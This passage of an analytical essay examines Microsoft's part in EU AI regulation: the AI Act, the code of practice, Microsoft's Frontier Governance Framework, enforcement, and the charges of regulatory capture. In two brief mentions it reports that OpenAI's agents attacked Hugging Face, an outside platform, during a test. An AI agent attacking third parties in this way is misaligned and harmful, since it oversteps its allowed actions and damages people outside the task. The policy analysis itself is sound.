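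Sharing responsibility does not settle how much each party must do. If a call centre uses a Microsoft speech service to score its workers' emotions, it is breaking the law and probably its contract. But should Microsoft have detected this, or made it technically impossible? Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported on the day of Crampton's post that the company wanted the EU to clarify what developers must do to prevent such breaches.

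The Commission partly answered this in guidelines that February. It expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts and, as far as is feasible and proportionate, to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. A contract clause alone would therefore probably not be enough, but how much more Microsoft would have to do depends on the product.

Crampton also asked when a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider with duties under the GPAI rules. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. For the model described above, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a customer would have to use more than 4 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, thousands of times less. Very few of Microsoft's customers are therefore likely to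 become model providers by fine-tuning.

In the post, Crampton mainly asked for implementation that is efficient, effective and consistent with international practice. She counted more than 60 pieces of secondary regulation, many of them unfinished, that would determine what companies had to do. She neither endorsed nor criticised the 10²⁵ threshold, and she did not mention licensing.

### The code of practice

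The code of practice for general-purpose models was one of those unfinished pieces. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and other participants could comment. Crampton wrote in her post that Microsoft was taking part, but she did not say what her office contributed or which provisions it wanted to change. The post is good evidence that the company was involved, but not that she personally negotiated the code.

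The final version of July 2025 has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Signatories fill in a standard form describing the model and keep it up to date for regulators and for companies that build on the model.
- **Copyright.** They adopt a copyright policy, respect website owners' machine-readable instructions when collecting data, do not circumvent paywalls, and give rights holders a way to complain.
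- **Safety and security.** They write a framework for managing systemic risks, report to the AI Office on each model they release, and report serious incidents. This chapter matters only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, can concentrate on whether the company keeps to the code, and the Commission can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. But signing gives no immunity and creates no legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised European standards can create that presumption, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in an October 2026 update, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

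Smith told Reuters on 18 July 2025 that Microsoft would "likely" sign the code but needed to read the documents. Microsoft signed later that month, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His objection has some force, since the code turns general duties into specific procedures. But Meta is still bound by those duties and has to show by other means that it meets them.

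The practical effect of signing the code depends on which models Microsoft provides. When Microsoft builds a product on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is normally the model's provider. Microsoft's own Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That amounts to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The safety chapter would apply only to Microsoft's larger models.

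### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft already had a document similar to the one the safety chapter requires, its Frontier Governance Framework. It published the framework in February 2025, five months before the final code, to fulfil a promise it and other AI companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

The framework covers three dangerous capabilities: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out offensive cyber operations, and acting with advanced autonomy. Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, to find out whether it is near the frontier. If it is, specialists examine it for the three capabilities and rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating leads to stronger safeguards and a further review. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment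 if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

This is close to the procedure in the code, but it would not satisfy the safety chapter by itself. The code also requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, which isn't among the framework's three capabilities. Under its own framework, Microsoft decides whether a risk is acceptable and can revise the rules, while a signatory to the code must explain its criteria and test results to a regulator, the AI Office, which can challenge them.

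Under the framework, Crampton, as Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews any changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them. Her office therefore helps maintain the system that Microsoft would adapt for the code, a more definite role than it had in the drafting. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on whether to release a high-risk model.

### Enforcement and postponement in 2026

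The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Meanwhile, the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

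| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
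| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. Crampton drew attention to the unfinished rules in a January 2025 post, but she did not ask for a delay, and the post was written too early to show what she or Microsoft thought of the one that followed.

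The EU did not postpone enforcement against model providers. In the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. The office can also have a model taken off the market. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so 3% would be roughly $8.5 billion.

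The office has few people to use these strong powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, that July. He urged the office to be more active.

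On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he had direct experience of the requests. If he is right, the code is voluntary mainly in that a company can choose how to achieve the same results.

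### Crampton on AI sovereignty

In July 2026, Crampton addressed European concern about dependence on foreign technology, telling Euronews during a UN summit in Geneva that "AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone". *Microsoft's AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (Allen, 2026) summarises the interview. By sovereignty she meant control over how a country deploys, governs and uses AI. She thought countries could keep that control while using the best technology from abroad, which they should adapt to their own laws, languages and values. She also warned that the digital divide between richer and poorer countries could become an even greater AI divide.

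Her definition leaves room for a law like the AI Act, which applies to foreign companies as well as European ones. It also suits Microsoft commercially, as Allen points out, because a government that accepts it can buy Microsoft's services without feeling it has given up sovereignty. A stricter definition would require domestic ownership of the models and data centres, so that a foreign government or supplier could not cut off access. Local laws and contracts with an American company can reduce that risk but not remove it.

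## The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation toward its interests and away from the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a good law that a company lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that officials wrote without industry influence. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies the term more loosely to any process by which special interests affect state intervention, which would cover most successful lobbying.

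Critics make two charges that people often conflate. One is that Microsoft asked for heavy rules to keep rivals out. In this classic model of capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies support strict requirements, such as licences, because newcomers will struggle to meet them. Digital rights groups and supporters of open-source software have raised this worry. The other charge is that Microsoft lobbied to weaken rules that would bind it. It comes mainly from campaign groups, above all Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, and from some members of the European Parliament. None of these critics names Crampton. They write about Microsoft, large technology companies as a group, or licensing in general.

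Both charges could be true. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does. The company then avoids new spending, while its competitors have to catch up. Such a company would support rules up to the level of its own practice and oppose anything stricter.

### Would licensing keep rivals out?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made one of the most detailed arguments that licensing concentrates power. He was responding to the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act and a white paper on frontier AI, not to Microsoft's blueprint, but the white paper also discussed licences.

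Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against misuse, any more than they can make a pen that cannot write a threat. A regulator that insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few companies with full access could then do far more than anyone else, including using the model to build better ones. A licensing board would decide who could join them. Howard thought this would open "an extremely strong path to regulatory capture", because control of the board would be so valuable. He preferred to regulate high-risk uses and leave development open.

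The argument doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith, which is a strength. But Howard also argued that limits on training compute are unenforceable, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model. If that were true, licensing could hardly give a few companies control of the technology. He could reply that licensing would still hold back everyone who obeys the law. His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because only its use does damage, also looks weak after 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a test.

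Press coverage of Microsoft's proposal also raised the worry about regulatory capture. Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune on the day the blueprint was published, reported fears that large companies would use licensing to keep out competitors. MediaPost quoted Ernesto Falcon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who had written that forcing developers to get permission was "likely to lead to stagnation and capture".

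Large companies were divided. Kahn reported that Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI and did not call for a new agency. IBM, which had its own interest in promoting open models, opposed a licensing regime in 2023. If licensing clearly favored incumbents, more of them would probably have asked for it.

The charge against Microsoft rests on four premises, which are not equally strong.

**Licences impose fixed costs, which weigh more on small firms.** Risk assessments, outside testing and staff to deal with the regulator cost money whatever the size of the developer. Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI*, discuss this problem for AI rules in general. Howell, an economist of regulation, worried that compliance would cost so much that only companies with deep pockets could take part. The following figures are invented and assume that a licence costs every developer $15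 million a year:

| Developer | Annual AI budget | Licence as share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | $10 billion | 0.15% |
| Larkfield | $300 million | 5% |
| Small laboratory | $5 million | 300% |

At least at first, the blueprint would not have covered the small laboratory, which could not pay a cost that the incumbent would hardly notice. Microsoft wanted to license only a "small number" of models at or near the frontier and to leave the rest of the market alone. Larkfield's training run would use about 83 million chip-hours and cost roughly $170 million, assuming $2 an hour. The licence would add about 9% to that. An economist at a US think tank similarly told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

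This reply gets weaker as training gets cheaper. If costs fell fourfold a year, the small laboratory could train a model like Larkfield's for less than $3 million after three years. If the capability threshold stayed fixed, it would need a licence costing more than five times as much as the training. The regulator could raise the threshold as the most advanced models improved, but it would then stop requiring licences for models that it had recently considered dangerous.

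Microsoft sells the data centre services that a licence would require, so it would earn money from some of the developers it wanted to regulate. Its defence is that a licensed data centre need not belong to a large cloud provider, that developers could build their own, and that Microsoft would need licences too. Larkfield could not realistically build its own, because 50,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion. But even without licensing, Larkfield would have to rent from a large operator, so the scheme would add to its dependence only if smaller operators dropped out because they could not meet the standards. Microsoft's own need for licences is a weaker defence than it may seem, since a company can gain from a cost that hurts its rivals more.

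**Developers of open models could not comply.** Kahn pointed out that anyone can download an open model and use it for almost anything, so its developer cannot know its customers as KY3C requires, however much money it spends. The blueprint's narrow scope protected most of these developers in 2023, but any whose model reached the threshold would have faced this problem. The letter on open models that Crampton signed in March 2024 is some evidence that the blueprint was not meant to exclude them, since it warned against regulating open-source development directly.

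**Incumbents supply the expertise used to set the threshold.** In the blueprint, Microsoft said that it and other leading developers would need to share their specialised knowledge to help governments define the threshold. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that policymakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Yet a regulator that refused their help might choose a threshold that made no technical sense. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason, and recommend that governments and civil society build up technical expertise of their own.

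The premises about expertise and open models hold up best. The premise about fixed costs is weak for a scheme limited to frontier models, but it grows stronger if the threshold stays the same while costs fall. The premise about data centres shows that Microsoft had a commercial interest, but that does not make its proposal wrong. Critics also cannot cite a resulting law, because the EU did not adopt licensing of frontier models and the US Congress has not enacted it.

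### Lobbying on the AI Act

Evidence for the second charge comes largely from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and obtains many of its documents through freedom of information requests. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which the group published in February 2023, argued that pressure from US companies had led the Parliament and the member governments to postpone decisions on general-purpose AI. The group counted at least 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests about the Act, according to Competition Policy International.

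A second investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), followed in November. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. MEPs registered 277 meetings, 185 of them with industry. Google and Microsoft had among the most meetings.

These numbers measure access. They say little about influence, because they don't show what officials did differently after a meeting. The group's documents are more revealing. During the final negotiations, Microsoft sent EU governments papers in which it asked them to:

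- remove references to independent experts from the duties of foundation model providers;
- exempt foundation models that were not on the market;
- limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, which would have left out text; and
- drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material.

The first two requests are hard to reconcile with the blueprint, which proposed having outside experts test models and notifying the government of large training runs, well before a model reaches the market. They also seem inconsistent with Smith's support for licensing in the US Senate that September. One possible explanation is that the Parliament's draft covered all foundation models, while Microsoft wanted strict rules only for the most capable. Even so, the papers are the best support for the accusation in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) that companies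 call for regulation in public and resist it in private.

On 13 October, Microsoft argued that the Act should focus on the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory took the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge. Microsoft may well have had some, but this inference is weaker, because the company's European blueprint had publicly asked for much the same thing in June.

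Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the group that members of Microsoft's "ethics team" met her in March 2023 and pushed for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. Her account is the closest any of this comes to involving Crampton. The team members may have come from Crampton's office, but the group doesn't name them, and there is no evidence that Crampton attended the meeting.

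The Act the EU adopted does regulate general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory says negotiators had severely weakened the duties by then. That may be true, but Microsoft did not get everything it asked for.

### Lobbying on the code of practice

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl investigated how the code of practice was drafted. *Coded for Privileged Access* describes workshops at which model providers, including Microsoft, met the experts who chaired the drafting. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool, voted on them, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft.

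The investigators also saw confidential lobby papers in which Microsoft and Google asked the drafters, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. It also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it.

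ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that several MEPs who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" about the drafts to the Commission. In Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with workshops for providers only. A better argument would have been that drafters need to ask the companies that will apply a code whether its measures are workable. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

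The two groups then complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's consultants (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the consultants, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024 while working on the code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, so they could have affected what the drafters read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, thought the ties could be a problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

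### The Mistral deal

The French start-up Mistral had lobbied for looser rules on some models while the EU was negotiating the Act, and the French government had argued that strict rules would hurt European companies. On 26 February 2024, less than three months after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Verdict reported that Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Mistral got access to Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft could offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers.

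Van Sparrentak told Reuters that the story of a European champion seemed to have been "a front for American-influenced big tech lobby" (Coulter and Foo). Microsoft and Mistral declined to comment. The French government denied having known about the partnership, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's partnership with Mistral raises lobbying concerns in the EU*. The Commission said it would analyse the agreement as part of its review of large companies' AI partnerships (BusinessLIVE, 2024). Benifei was milder than van Sparrentak, calling Mistral's lobbying "legitimate but strong".

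Unless it is known when Microsoft and Mistral started talking, their deal is weak evidence that Mistral was a front for Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, told Euronews that the deal might deserve further scrutiny if the talks had overlapped with the lobbying. But Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, and a company can find an American investor after a law is settled. The British competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), but that decision did not concern lobbying.

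### Telling capture from ordinary advocacy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. They asked how industry influences policy on general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine.

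Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening or would work. Their views support the second charge more than the first. Most also did not think industry had already captured US policy. One expert gave the example of Microsoft, which hired a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, for a policy job and later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

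The sample was small, and the researchers chose it partly for convenience. They showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The counts show in how many interviews a mechanism came up, not how often it changes a law.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they say they did not measure the extent of capture. Their categories include breaking existing laws, which can happen without any influence on regulators. Before discussing their differences, the two people labelling each article chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 cases.

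*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on possible US rules for AI. One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The study found little support for the idea that companies do this through public comments alone, since businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of similar length. But companies can also influence officials in private meetings, which the study did not cover.

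Tran and colleagues also repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture. The group may have been right, or others may have asked for the same thing. Stronger evidence would include drafts from before and after the lobbying, officials' recorded reasons for the change, and an independent assessment of whether the change left the public worse off. Knowing whether people with no financial stake wanted the same change would also help.

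The downgrading of discrimination in the code comes closest to meeting these tests, because the lobby papers and successive drafts are known, but the drafters' reasons are not. If they downgraded discrimination because they thought the Act's definition of systemic risk did not cover it, Microsoft and Google had merely persuaded them with a legal argument. If they did it to stop the companies from refusing to sign, and people lost protection as a result, the case for capture would be much stronger.
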